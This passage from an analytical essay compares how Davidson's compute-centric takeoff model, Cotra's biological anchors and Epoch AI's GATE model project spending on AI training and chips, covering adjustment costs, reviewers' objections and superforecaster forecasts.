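| Ceiling on world spending on FLOP | 10% of GWP, beside an older 30% | 10%, implied by the ceiling on the largest run |
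| Ceiling on the largest run | 3% of GWP, from the older 30% | about 1% of GWP |
| Ceiling on hardware R&D | 3% of GWP | 1% of GWP |
| Growth of the largest run's share | 110% in one place, 75% in another | "~3X per year", and also 72% |

The summary is the better guide to the released model, and it attributes the 1% ceiling on hardware R&D to that model. The lower ceiling makes sense given how Davidson calculated the older one. In the draft, he assumed that semiconductor revenue would approach $30 trillion a year and that R&D would take about a sixth of it, or $5 trillion. He then halved this to $2.5 trillion, or 3% of GWP, because world R&D was only about $2 trillion. The same steps starting from $10 trillion give about $0.8 trillion, close to 1% of GWP. Growing at 17% a year from $70 billion, hardware R&D would reach that level in about 15 years, compared with 21 years for the older ceiling.

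The summary gives conflicting figures for how fast the share grows. It gives both 72% a year, which means a factor of about two, and a threefold rise, which means 110%. The lower rate is probably the intended one, because the summary gives three years for a tenfold rise in the share. That fits growth of 72% to 75%, whereas at 110% the rise would take about two years. "Threefold" also roughly describes growth in the whole cost of the run, which rises by a factor of 2.6 a year at 97%.

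### A billion-dollar run after wake-up

If a run costs $1 billion at wake-up and its share of world spending can rise tenfold, the rise takes about 3.1 years at 75% a year. World spending grows by a factor of 1.97 in that time, so the run then costs 10 × 1.97, or about $20 billion. If the share can rise a hundredfold, the rise takes about 6.1 years, world spending grows by a factor of 3.9, and the run then costs about $390 billion. Once the share stops rising, the cost doubles only every 3.2 years.

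| Years after wake-up | Share can rise tenfold | Share can rise a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | $1bn |
| 1 | $2.6bn | $2.6bn |
| 2 | $7bn | $7bn |
| 3 | $18bn | $18bn |
| 4 | $24bn | $48bn |
| 6 | $37bn | $337bn |
| 8 | $58bn | $581bn |
| 10 | $90bn | $903bn |

How far spending can grow matters more than whether it grows at 75% or 110%. If it can grow tenfold, the faster rate gives $19 billion after three years instead of $18 billion. If it can grow a hundredfold, the faster rate gives about $196 billion after four years instead of $48 billion, but by the seventh year both rates give the same spending. If it can grow a thousandfold, a run growing at 97% would pass the $1 trillion ceiling after about seven years.

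The right-hand column needs some caution. If no run can take more than 10% of world spending on FLOP, a $1 billion run with hundredfold room takes 0.1% of it, so the world must already spend $1 trillion a year on FLOP. That is nearly twice the $550 billion a year that the semiconductor industry earned in the early 2020s. Tenfold room requires only $100 billion. Hundredfold room makes more sense for a cheaper run, or if developers could also train AI on the chips in phones and laptops. The released model's median room in 2030 is about tenfold, because the median estimate counts only separate graphics chips.

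### Does one trigger for everyone make sense?

The date at which AI reaches the 6% trigger depends partly on how hard the most difficult tasks are assumed to be. The model's code calculates the effective compute needed for each level of automation from two numbers, the requirement for AGI and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. With Davidson's best guesses, AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, 20% automation takes 10³², and 6% takes about 5 × 10³⁰. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder, so that AGI takes 10³⁹, but leaves 20% automation at 10³², the requirement for 6% falls to about 5 × 10²⁹. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks. If a forecaster instead expects a new training technique to lead straight from 20% to 100%, so that both levels take about 10³² FLOP, wake-up comes about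 three years later.

This happens because the code spaces the levels of automation in fixed proportions, so a wider gap above 20% also means a wider gap below it. Davidson argues that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably lie close together below it too. This is a reasonable default, but anyone who changes the requirement for AGI should check how the wake-up date has changed before relying on the spending path.

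It is also unlikely that everyone would wake up at once. The share can start rising as soon as one developer and its backers are convinced, but world spending can speed up only when chipmakers and their suppliers commit to factories that take years to build. Suppose the developer wakes up three years before the chip industry, whose output grows at 6% a year until then. After three years, the $1 billion run has grown to about $11 billion, instead of the $18 billion it would have reached if both had woken up together. A single convinced buyer therefore accounts for most of the growth in the first few years, and assuming a single wake-up date makes little difference. The assumption matters more once the share has reached its limit, because world spending is then the only source of growth and new factories would be arriving three years late.

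An external reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, doesn't dispute the 6% or the single date. The reviewer suggests measuring takeoff from wake-up by default, to give readers one less concept to remember, which would leave the spending path unchanged. Two of the reviewer's other criticisms concern the trigger. The first is that Davidson should test the model against the past, for instance by running it from 2012 and comparing the next ten years with what happened. Such a test could check the growth rates before wake-up but not the trigger, since AI in those years was far from automating 6% of tasks. The second is that nobody publishes a measure of how many tasks AI could automate, which makes it hard to tell whether wake-up has already happened.

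The reviewer also objects that the model leaves out the delay between building an AI system and putting it to use. If companies take years to reorganise their work, AI that could do 6% of tasks may earn very little at first. Investors who judge by demonstrations would still wake up on time and those who wait for revenue would wake up late, but the model does not distinguish between them.

Wake-up also cannot be undone in the model, because its AI systems never become less able to do tasks. In reality, if AI automated the easy tasks and then stalled for lack of good training data, disappointed investors might cut their spending for years, as they have after earlier periods of enthusiasm for AI. Davidson says he does not model firms' profit incentives, but he allows for a milder problem, in which companies that cannot earn enough from AI might be unable to pay for training runs much above $5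 billion, even after wake-up.

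## How does GATE choose how much to invest?

GATE calculates AI spending rather than taking its growth rate as an input. Its imaginary planner invests in AI whenever the consumption this will bring later is worth more than the consumption people give up now. GATE has no equivalent of Davidson's wake-up, because the planner understands AI's potential from the start of the simulation. Spending can therefore jump to a very high level in the first year, and with Epoch AI's default settings it does.

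### Who makes the choice

The planner acts for a representative agent, a single household that stands for everyone in the world. *GATE* takes this set-up from the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model, a standard economic model of how much a society should save. *GATE* has no investors with their own money and plans, and no lenders or company balance sheets, although Epoch AI sometimes refers to "investors".

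A market would lead this household to the same outcome as the planner if markets were competitive, people could trade every good and every risk, and nobody's spending had side effects on others. Research violates the last condition, because a company that discovers a better algorithm can't keep all the benefits to itself. *GATE* therefore presents the planner's path as a benchmark, and as a reasonable forecast only if the main markets turn out to be competitive. The model has no wages, prices or interest rates, so a forecaster can't check its path against, for example, government borrowing rates.

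### The objective and the budget

The planner tries to make this sum as large as possible:

welfare = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − g) × t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t. The discount rate β, 5% by default, makes later consumption count for less. Population growth g, 0.25% a year, partly offsets the discount because more people will be alive to consume. The exponent η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If consumption per person doubles, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to the household as before.

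In each year the planner can spend no more than the economy produces:

L × c + I_Q + R_H + R_S + I_K ≤ Y

Y is world output, about $110 trillion at the start, and L is the number of people. The other terms are the four kinds of investment.

| Symbol | What the money buys | What it changes | Rough actual level at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_Q | Chips, chip factories and data centres | The stock of compute | $200 billion a year |
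| R_H | Hardware research | FLOP per dollar of chips bought later | $100 billion a year |
| R_S | Software research | Effective compute from every chip, old and new | $5 billion a year |
| I_K | Buildings, machinery and other ordinary capital | The rest of the economy's equipment | About $30 trillion a year |

The planner also divides compute between training and running AI, and human workers among tasks. A computer program solves for all these choices by adjusting 800 numbers at once, five for each of 160 years. It starts from a guess, works out how welfare would change if each number were slightly different, and adjusts the numbers to raise welfare until the gains are negligible. Epoch AI warns that for some settings the program may stop at a poor solution.

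### From a dollar of chips to more output

When GATE's planner moves a dollar from consumption into chips this year, part of it covers adjustment costs (the extra cost of expanding quickly) and the rest buys chips. Training AI on these chips lets it do harder tasks, and running AI on them provides "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do.

Extra training earns little at first. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and that share doesn't rise until the largest training run is equivalent to about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. A finished model with a lot of running time can match one with about 300 times as much training, so the run itself only has to reach about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 200 times its starting size. From there, each tenfold increase in the run's size lets AI do another 15% of all tasks, until it can do them all at the equivalent of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP.

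The number of digital workers depends on how hard the task is. Replacing one person takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. The model initially sets aside 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI, which could support ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, if AI could do that task.

Output follows from two equations:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

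T = (average over all tasks of N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is ordinary capital, A is a constant, N is the number of human and digital workers on a task, and T is the economy's effective labour. By default, ρ is −0.65. A negative ρ means that extra work on one task can't fully make up for too little work on another, so the tasks that only people can do limit output. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks, and the people who had done them moved to the other 70%, effective labour would be about 2.5 times its level without automation. With the same capital, output would be 1.8 times as high.

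Research spending raises the growth rate of efficiency, but with sharply diminishing returns. The growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to R_S^0.14, where R_S is software research spending, so ten times the spending makes growth only 38% faster. Going from $5 billion to $50 billion a year would raise the growth rate from 70% to about 97% a year. That is cheap, because the improvement applies to every chip already installed, but making growth another 38% faster would cost an additional $450 billion a year. Hardware research has the same exponent but improves only chips bought afterwards.

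### Balancing consumption now against output later

The planner should keep investing until the last dollar costs as much welfare today as it brings later. For each kind of investment, that means

c₀^(−η) = sum over all years t of e^(−βt) × c_t^(−η) × r_t

The left side is the value of a dollar to people today. On the right, r_t is the extra output that the last dollar yields in year t, including any saving on later investment. If the right side is larger for chips than for machinery, the planner moves money from machinery to chips. The planner uses the same test to divide compute between training AI and running it.

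Faster growth raises the return an investment must earn. A dollar invested for one year has to earn about β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. The required return is about 8% when consumption grows at 2% a year and 34% when it grows at 20%. If consumption per person rose tenfold in ten years, a dollar received at the end of the decade would be worth about two cents today, so the last dollar invested now would have to return $46. The planner still invests heavily in AI because the expected returns in the model are very large.

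### Adjustment costs

Buyers can't double the world's stock of AI chips in a year at normal prices, since factories, lithography machines and skilled staff take time to add. *GATE* represents this with a formula that connects the money spent, I_Q, with the value of the chips received, I_q:

I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × [ (1 + a × x)^χ − 1 ], where x = I_q × H / Q

As before, Q is the stock of compute and H is the FLOP per year per dollar. The year's new chips as a share of the stock are x. The timescale a is 2 years, roughly how long it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent χ is 4. Epoch AI uses 2 for ordinary capital and chose a higher value for chips because it judged them harder to expand.

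| New chips as a share of the stock | Spending per dollar of chips | Cost of the last dollar of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.34 | $1.73 |
| 30% | $2.31 | $4.10 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $8 |
| 100% | $10 | $27 |
| 200% | $39 | $125 |

Since chips lose 30% of their capacity a year, the second row is the cost of keeping the stock constant. The formula applies this cost to replacing worn-out chips as well as to growth, which seems too harsh. The accompanying explanation may also mislead. Epoch AI says that with a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2, a buyer who invests as much as the existing stock is worth loses about 70% of the money. The formula gives a loss of 27%, so 70% is roughly the share that survives.

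A small example shows how these costs and the discount rate affect the planner's choice. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion this year and would produce the same in a year's time ten years from now. Each dollar of chips bought today adds $5 to output in that later year. To keep the algebra short, let η be 1, so that welfare is the logarithm of consumption. The world already has $20 trillion worth of chips, and q trillion dollars' worth of new ones costs q + q²/40, which is the milder formula for ordinary capital. The planner buys chips until

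(1 + q/20) / (100 − q − q²/40) = 5 × e^(−10β) / (100 + 5q)

| Discount rate | Spending without adjustment costs | Spending with adjustment costs | Chips received with adjustment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $31.1 trillion | $19.7 trillion | $14.5 trillion |
| 5% | $25.3 trillion | $15.6 trillion | $12.0 trillion |
| 7% | $19.8 trillion | $11.9 trillion | $9.6 trillion |

At a 5% discount rate, adjustment costs reduce spending by almost 40% and the chips received by more than half. Raising the rate to 7% cuts spending by another quarter. Adjustment costs also make it cheaper to spread purchases over time. Two purchases of $6 trillion in successive years would cost about $13.6 trillion in total, if no chips wore out in between, compared with $15.6 trillion for a single purchase of $12 trillion.

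The formula still allows spending to jump, because it depends on how many chips the planner adds relative to the existing stock, not on last year's spending. If Epoch AI had put a cost on changing spending from one year to the next, AI investment would have to climb gradually from today's level.

### The default run

At its launch in March 2025, *GATE* immediately assigned 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux*, by GATE co-authors Potlogea and Ho (2025), reported that the default run puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The model's starting values for chips and research add up to about $305 billion a year, so the planner spends about 80 times what the world actually spent.

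The money comes largely from investment that would otherwise go to ordinary capital. The world saves about 27% of its output, or $30 trillion a year, and ordinary capital depreciates by about $29 trillion a year. If people kept consuming as much as before and $25 trillion of their saving went to AI, the stock of ordinary capital would shrink by about 5% in a year, which would lower output by about 2%. The planner evidently accepts that loss to automate sooner.

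World output in the default run grows by 23% in 2027, a figure Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive. They find that growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30%, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50% to 70%. They were surprised to see such growth so long before full automation. According to *GATE*, investment in the default run comes well before the revenue because the planner is paying for automation that hasn't happened yet.

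Much of this spending may go to adjustment costs instead of chips. *GATE* predicts that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, or about $11 trillion a year. How many chips the planner would get for that sum in the first year depends on the starting stock, which Epoch AI's figures leave uncertain. If the stock is the 10²⁸ FLOP a year set aside for running AI, it is worth about $10 billion, and the formula turns $11 trillion into about $43 billion of chips. If it is 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, an upper estimate for all the world's AI hardware, the planner gets about $470 billion of chips. In both cases, adjustment costs take more than 95% of the money. The planner's lead over actual buyers is therefore much smaller in chips than in dollars, so quoting only the dollars exaggerates how much computing power the model calls for.

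### Why doesn't the world spend $25 trillion?

The planner may be right that the world should invest far more. Potlogea and Ho note that workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, and that AI able to do every task could capture much of this. With the default discount rate, and consumption per person twice today's level, $50 trillion in ten years is worth about $11 trillion now. A $25 trillion investment could then be justified if it brought full automation forward by two or three years. Potlogea and Ho see their results as some evidence that current investment is too low, but add that anyone acting on this should also weigh the harms AI development may do.

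That argument assumes that full automation is certain, as it is in the default run. Real investors may think AI will stall. Epoch AI offers an optional setting for this, in which the planner starts with several possible limits to automation, assigns a probability to each, and rules out a limit once AI passes it. At a 5% discount rate in the two-date example above, a 50% chance that the chips return nothing cuts spending from $15.6 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Most of the drop comes from the lower expected return, since chips certain to return $2.50 per dollar would attract about $5.9 trillion. The rest comes from the risk, because the chips pay off only when they make people much richer, and an extra dollar is then worth less to them.

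Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could reach 100%. Combined with a setting for research spillovers, this cut the first year's AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. The effect is milder than in the example, probably because the planner benefits from the first 30% of automation in either case. Epoch AI describes two ways of updating the probabilities, which matters for users who set their own. In its example, the planner starts with a 50% chance of a limit at half of all tasks, 30% of a limit at four-fifths and 20% of no limit. Once automation passes the first limit, the planner splits that 50% equally between the other two possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. The rule in *GATE* keeps their proportions and gives 60% and 40%.

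Spillovers are another reason why companies might spend less than the planner, since a firm that pays for research captures only part of the benefit. The setting for this, the "R&D wedge", divides research spending by a number ξ when the planner estimates its effect. With a wedge of 10, Potlogea and Ho found that the first year's investment hardly changed. The small exponent on research helps to explain this. If growth depends on (R/ξ)^0.14, a wedge of 10 lowers the expected return by only 28%. (The derivative printed in *GATE* lacks a factor of 1/ξ, and as it stands it would raise the expected return.)

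This result doesn't show that spillovers are unimportant, because the wedge applies only to hardware and software research, and most of the spillovers that worry AI companies may come from training. A trained model is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, which is why *GATE* compares training to research. If rivals can imitate a model within months, its developer may earn only a small part of the model's value to the economy, whereas the planner counts all of it.

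Investors may also expect regulation that slows the use of AI, or special taxes on its profits. They may think that physical tasks will need costly robots, whereas in the model, AI without a body can replace a person at any task. Or they may be slow to believe in something unprecedented. Potlogea and Ho list these reasons and admit they can't identify the main one. They also acknowledge that investors may see flaws in the model that its makers have missed.

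Some of GATE's inputs are certainly weak. Epoch AI names the four that matter most: how much training compute full automation takes, how soon before then AI starts automating new tasks, and the returns to hardware and to software research. Its plausible range for the first is 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The central figure comes from Cotra's biological anchors, so an error there would also affect GATE's spending. The steep exponent for chips is also a judgement, and it strongly affects how many dollars the planner needs.

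### When workers can't change jobs

By default, GATE assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to tasks it can't do. An optional setting assumes they never move. In the earlier example, where AI supplies unlimited labour for 30% of tasks, effective labour then rises to only 1.7 times its level without automation, instead of 2.5 times, because the displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks. Neither assumption is realistic, but the true effect should lie between the two.

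| Settings | AI investment in the first year | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% of GWP | 23% in 2027; can pass 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks |
| R&D wedge of 10 | Almost unchanged | Not reported |
| Wedge and uncertainty | About 15% of GWP | Not reported |
| Wedge, uncertainty and no change of jobs | Not reported | 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks; above 30% around full automation |

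In the last row, the planner is no longer uncertain by the time AI can do 40% of tasks, because it has ruled out the limit at 30%. The slower growth at that point probably comes from workers stuck in automated jobs and from smaller investments in earlier years. Growth of 12% would still match the fastest rates in East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Potlogea and Ho take this as a sign that rapid growth doesn't depend on optimistic settings. But the test is narrower than it looks, because all the versions use the same automation curve and the same formula for combining tasks.

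### Objections from economists

Ben Golub, an economist who wrote an extensive review of the model for Epoch AI, thought it worth publishing and especially liked its treatment of hardware and software. His main worry was that ρ is fixed, while AI's relationship with human workers may change as AI improves. An AI that now handles routine work for an expert might later supervise or replace that expert, and a constant can't represent that change. *GATE* says that these relationships are probably more complex than the model allows and will change over time. Golub also wanted the model to include new tasks that appear as AI takes over old ones, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. Epoch AI lists the lack of new tasks as a limitation too, and leaves it for later versions.

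Golub also objected that taxes, subsidies and market failures would move actual investment away from the planner's choice, and he thought Epoch AI could add them with little effort. They could push spending up as well as down. In a market where the winner takes most of the profit, companies may overinvest to get ahead, and they also ignore some of the risks that AI poses to everyone else. The R&D wedge accounts only for underinvestment in research. *GATE* says users can already try taxes on hardware or limits on training runs, and it lists competition between firms as future work. The lack of competition in the model is a serious gap for forecasters, because a race between a few companies could bring real spending closer to the planner's level for reasons unrelated to welfare.

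Golub also disliked the idea of "accumulating" labour. He argued that algorithms and specialised equipment accumulate, while companies switch digital workers on and off. Epoch AI accepts that the phrase is a metaphor, but keeps it to stress that AI could eventually replace people at every task. This dispute doesn't change any number in the model, but Golub's question about running costs might. The model assumes that a larger training run makes hard tasks cheaper to perform, yet companies usually charge the most for their largest models. A larger model might solve a problem in fewer steps, but Golub wanted Epoch AI to explain this.

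The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were more sceptical of the forecast. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Growth that fast would need large gains in nearly every part of the world economy, including housing, health care and mining by hand. Potlogea and Ho of Epoch AI also call the figure extremely unlikely. Even so, Benzell went into the discussion 90% confident that the model would be useful for exploring scenarios.

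Their objections to the structure are harder to answer. Benzell thought the curve that turns compute into automation had little justification, although everything else depends on it. *GATE* defends the curve as a simple shape that users can replace, and Epoch AI admits that its evidence on when automation picks up is weak. Fradkin added that automating a task may do little for output. Software now transcribes his podcast, for example, but without it there would probably be no transcript, so the software hasn't freed anyone to do other work.

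Benzell also objected that the model uses a single number, ρ, for how easily any task can replace any other, so trimming a hedge can replace driving a bus as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. *GATE* bases ρ on published estimates for whole economies, and Fradkin acknowledged that macroeconomists often do this. The shortcut matters more here than usual because ρ determines how much the last human tasks hold back growth, and therefore how much an early investment in AI can earn.

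GATE's assumption that AI can do 10% of tasks at the start does have a source, although Empiricrafting also makes fun of it and Benzell said the number came from nowhere. Epoch AI worked backwards from the share of world output spent on computing, which had reached about 0.1% by the 2000s, and found that GATE's equations imply 10%. It then compared this with an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation had changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. The 10% is still a loose guess, because the first calculation relies on the model being right and the second measures something different.

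## How far apart are the three spending paths, and does the gap change the forecasts?

If wake-up comes in 2030, the largest training run in Davidson's framework costs about seven times as much as Cotra's by 2035. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let Cotra's smaller budget buy the same effective compute only two or three years later. GATE's figure is far larger than either, but it covers the whole world's annual investment in AI, not a single training run.

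### The paths in common units

The table assumes that gross world product (GWP) is $110 trillion in 2025 and grows by 3% a year. Cotra's column uses her 2.5-year doubling time. Davidson's columns assume that the largest run costs $4 billion at wake-up in 2030 and that its share of world spending can still rise tenfold. Percentages are shares of GWP.

| Year | Biological anchors: largest run | Compute-centric framework: largest run | Compute-centric framework: world spending on FLOP | GATE: all AI investment |
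|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1bn (0.0009%) | $0.1bn (0.0001%) | about $150bn (0.1%) | $25tn (24%) |
| 2030 | $4bn (0.003%) | $4bn (0.003%) | $400bn (0.3%) | $31tn (if still 24%) |
| 2035 | $16bn (0.01%) | $120bn (0.08%) | $1.2tn (0.8%) | $35tn (if still 24%) |
| 2040 | $64bn (0.04%) | $360bn (0.2%) | $3.6tn (2.1%) | $41tn (if still 24%) |

In Davidson's path, one run's share of world spending finishes its tenfold rise about three years after wake-up. World spending triples in five years and grows ninefold in ten, so the run costs $4 billion × 10 × 3 = $120 billion in 2035 and $4 billion × 10 × 9 = $360 billion in 2040. The world-spending column follows from his limit of 10% for one run. A $4 billion run whose share can still grow tenfold must take 1% of world spending, which is therefore $400 billion.

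The two largest-run columns agree in 2030 because Davidson, in the *Takeoff speeds report*, chose $4 billion to match Cotra's projection. But growth of 75% a year from PaLM's $10 million in 2022 gives only about $95 million in 2025, a tenth of Cotra's number. Davidson also says AI companies buy computation about three times more cheaply than ordinary cloud customers, so the 2030 run might cost its developer closer to $1 billion. The same discount would apply to Cotra's runs, so it doesn't change the comparison.

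The gap is widest in 2033, when the share reaches its limit and spending in the Compute-Centric Framework is about eight times that in Biological Anchors. After that, spending grows 22% a year in the Compute-Centric Framework and 28% a year in Biological Anchors, so the gap slowly narrows until Biological Anchors reaches its spending cap.

Wake-up in 2030 is also a little early by Davidson's estimates. He expects a $1 billion run in 2030 to use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute, so a $4 billion run would use 8 × 10²⁹. AI that can do 6% of tasks needs about six times as much. With Cotra's trends for chips and algorithms, and with spending growing at 6% a year until wake-up, developers would reach that level around 2033. With wake-up that year, the largest run would cost about $33 billion in 2035 and $220 billion in 2040. If wake-up came in 2035, the largest run would cost about $5 billion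 that year, a third of Cotra's figure. Spending would later overtake her path and reach about $160 billion in 2040.

Only the 2025 figure in the GATE column comes from the default run. To give a sense of scale, the later figures assume that AI spending stays at 24% of output. They could be too low, because output in the default run grows much faster than 3%, or too high, because the planner could lower the share.

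*GATE* counts all investment, so the fairest comparison is with Davidson's world spending on FLOP. GATE's 2025 investment is about 170 times Davidson's figure, but the two are much closer in the value of the chips acquired. After adjustment costs, GATE's planner gets chips worth between $43 billion and $470 billion in its first year, while Davidson's path implies about $150 billion in 2025 and $400 billion in 2030. Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from GATE's very steep cost of buying chips quickly.

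### What is a bigger budget worth in years?

Cotra's largest run doesn't reach $120 billion until 2042, seven years after Davidson's. But her developers can buy the same amount of effective compute much sooner, because each dollar keeps buying more. Davidson compares the growth rates of the three components of effective compute directly, counting only people's investment, before AI does any of the research.

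| Component | Biological anchors | Compute-centric framework after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 28%, then 3% at the cap | 97%, then 22% once the share stops rising |
| FLOP per dollar | 28% | about 25%, rising towards 88% over more than a decade |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 28% | 31% |
| Effective compute | 84%, then 59% | about 153% at first |

At Cotra's 84% growth rate, effective compute grows tenfold in 2.7 years, so a developer with ten times the budget is 2.7 years ahead. Once spending reaches her cap and growth falls to 59%, that developer is 3.9 years ahead. Davidson's spending lead of six to eight times equals two to two and a half years of growth at Cotra's 84% rate. Just after wake-up, when Davidson's effective compute grows at 153%, a tenfold budget puts a developer only a year and a half ahead.

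Other uncertain inputs matter as much as the spending path or more. Davidson assumes that software research is about half as effective for AGI as it has been for image recognition, partly to stay consistent with Cotra. Without that discount, AGI would arrive about three years earlier, a shift at least as large as the one from choosing between two spending rules. The size of the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI matters more still. Davidson's best guess is 10,000-fold, but he wouldn't be surprised by tenfold or by a hundred-millionfold. At 84% a year, a tenfold gap takes 2.7 years to cross and a hundred-millionfold gap takes 22 years.

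Spending also affects the other two components, which the two models treat differently. Davidson points out that anyone planning a $1 trillion training run should be willing to spend $500 billion on research that doubles FLOP per dollar, since that would halve the cost of the run. In his model, hardware research grows faster after wake-up and chips eventually improve faster, whereas in Cotra's, chips improve on a fixed schedule regardless of spending. Comparing only the cost of the largest run therefore misses part of wake-up's effect.

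Davidson also defends letting the largest training run cost about four times Cotra's cap. He argues that weaker AI systems will already be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time anyone trains AGI, so a trillion-dollar run would look less extravagant than it does today. This is reasonable if AI earns money as soon as it can do the work, but slow adoption would weaken the argument.

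### Faster spending, or AI doing the research?

Davidson calculates that crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take 11 to 15 years at Cotra's growth rates. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a much faster median takeoff, 3.6 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, among his simulations in which AGI arrives before 2100. The median date for AGI is 2045.

Davidson speeds up spending and also lets AI do some of the research, and either or both of these changes could explain the difference. Replacing only Cotra's spending rule with his, while keeping her growth rates for chips and algorithms, which add up to 56%, isolates the effect of spending.

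| Spending rule | Years to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| Cotra's, below the cap | 11 |
| Cotra's, at the cap | 15 to 16 |
| Davidson's, share can still rise a hundredfold | 6 |
| Davidson's, share can still rise tenfold | 9 |
| Davidson's, share can still roughly double | 11 |
| Davidson's, share already at its limit | 12 |

Faster spending brings the forecast forward by five years if the share has plenty of room to rise, but makes no difference if it has little. Once the share can't rise any further, spending grows slightly more slowly under Davidson's rule than under Cotra's.

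Most of the room for the spending share to rise will probably be gone by the time AI can do 20% of tasks. Reaching that milestone requires about 20 times as much effective compute as wake-up. At 153% a year that takes two years, in which the share rises more than fourfold. If the share had room to rise tenfold at wake-up, it can only about double after the milestone. So the rush of spending mainly makes AI arrive earlier. It shortens the time from wake-up to the milestone from about three and a half years to two, but has little effect on the length of the period Davidson calls takeoff.

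Davidson tests the second change by rerunning his scenarios without the speed-up from AI automation. The short, medium and long scenarios differ in how far away AGI is. The aggressive and conservative scenarios are faster and slower versions of the medium one.

| Scenario | All cognitive tasks, without AI automation | All cognitive tasks, with it | R&D tasks, without AI automation | R&D tasks, with it |
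|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16.5 years | 3.7 years | 8.8 years | 4.4 years |
| Medium | 14.0 years | 5.0 years | 12.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Long | 63.6 years | 15.7 years | 56.8 years | 18.0 years |
| Aggressive | 0.9 years | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Conservative | 46.5 years | 27.0 years | 49.4 years | 32.3 years |

He concludes that AI automation makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. In the medium scenario, removing automation lengthens takeoff from 5 years to 14, even though spending still accelerates after wake-up. That is within the 11 to 15 years that Cotra's growth rates give, which agrees with the calculation above that most of the difference in takeoff length comes from AI automation.

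Without automation, the short scenario takes longer than the medium one to go from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks, even though AGI is closer. The likely reason is a shortage of chips. If AGI takes little computation to train, developers will have it before the world has enough chips to run AI in place of all the workers. The shortage matters less in research, which employs far fewer people, and the short scenario is faster than the medium one for R&D tasks. When AGI takes little computation to train, the binding limit is world spending on FLOP, which Cotra's rule doesn't track.

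The split between spending and automation isn't perfectly clean, because AI also raises spending. In Davidson's simplified equations, AI adds to the growth of world output by

0.5 × share of cognitive tasks automated × growth of effective compute

Spending on FLOP speeds up by the same amount. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds 10 percentage points to spending growth when it does 20% of tasks. AI's contribution exceeds the 22 points that come from people's own efforts only when it does about 45% of tasks. In software and hardware research, AI becomes the larger source of growth at about 25%. Davidson says these thresholds would be somewhat higher if he counted bottlenecks, meaning tasks that hold up everything else until they are done. He also thinks the spending effect is too weak, because people would probably direct AI towards making more chips if chips were scarce. Even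 so, for roughly the first half of automation, people's own efforts still account for most spending growth, and AI shortens takeoff mainly through research.

### The superforecasters' much lower path

Cotra and Davidson seem much closer to each other than either is to the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risks. One question asked how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median superforecaster said $35 million for 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that spending had already passed that figure by 2023. The forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years.

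At that rate the largest run costs about $130 million in 2040 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's path passes $300 billion by 2050, more than a thousand times the superforecasters' figure. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, many superforecasters estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a company would pay. She also allowed for unreleased runs costing two to eight times as much as the most expensive public one. The tournament's question covered unreleased models too, but the forecasters' written reasons don't mention them. Even an eightfold correction would raise their 2024 figure to only $280 million.

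The Forecasting Research Institute then put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, changing five inputs at once. The last column below gives an estimate of how each change alone would affect the effective compute a developer could afford in 2050, compared with Cotra's 2020 inputs.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Effect in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1bn (2025) | $35m (2024) | 29 times less |
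| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 40 to 60 times less |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2020), later 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | nearly twice as much |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 15 times less |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | more, up to the model's limit |

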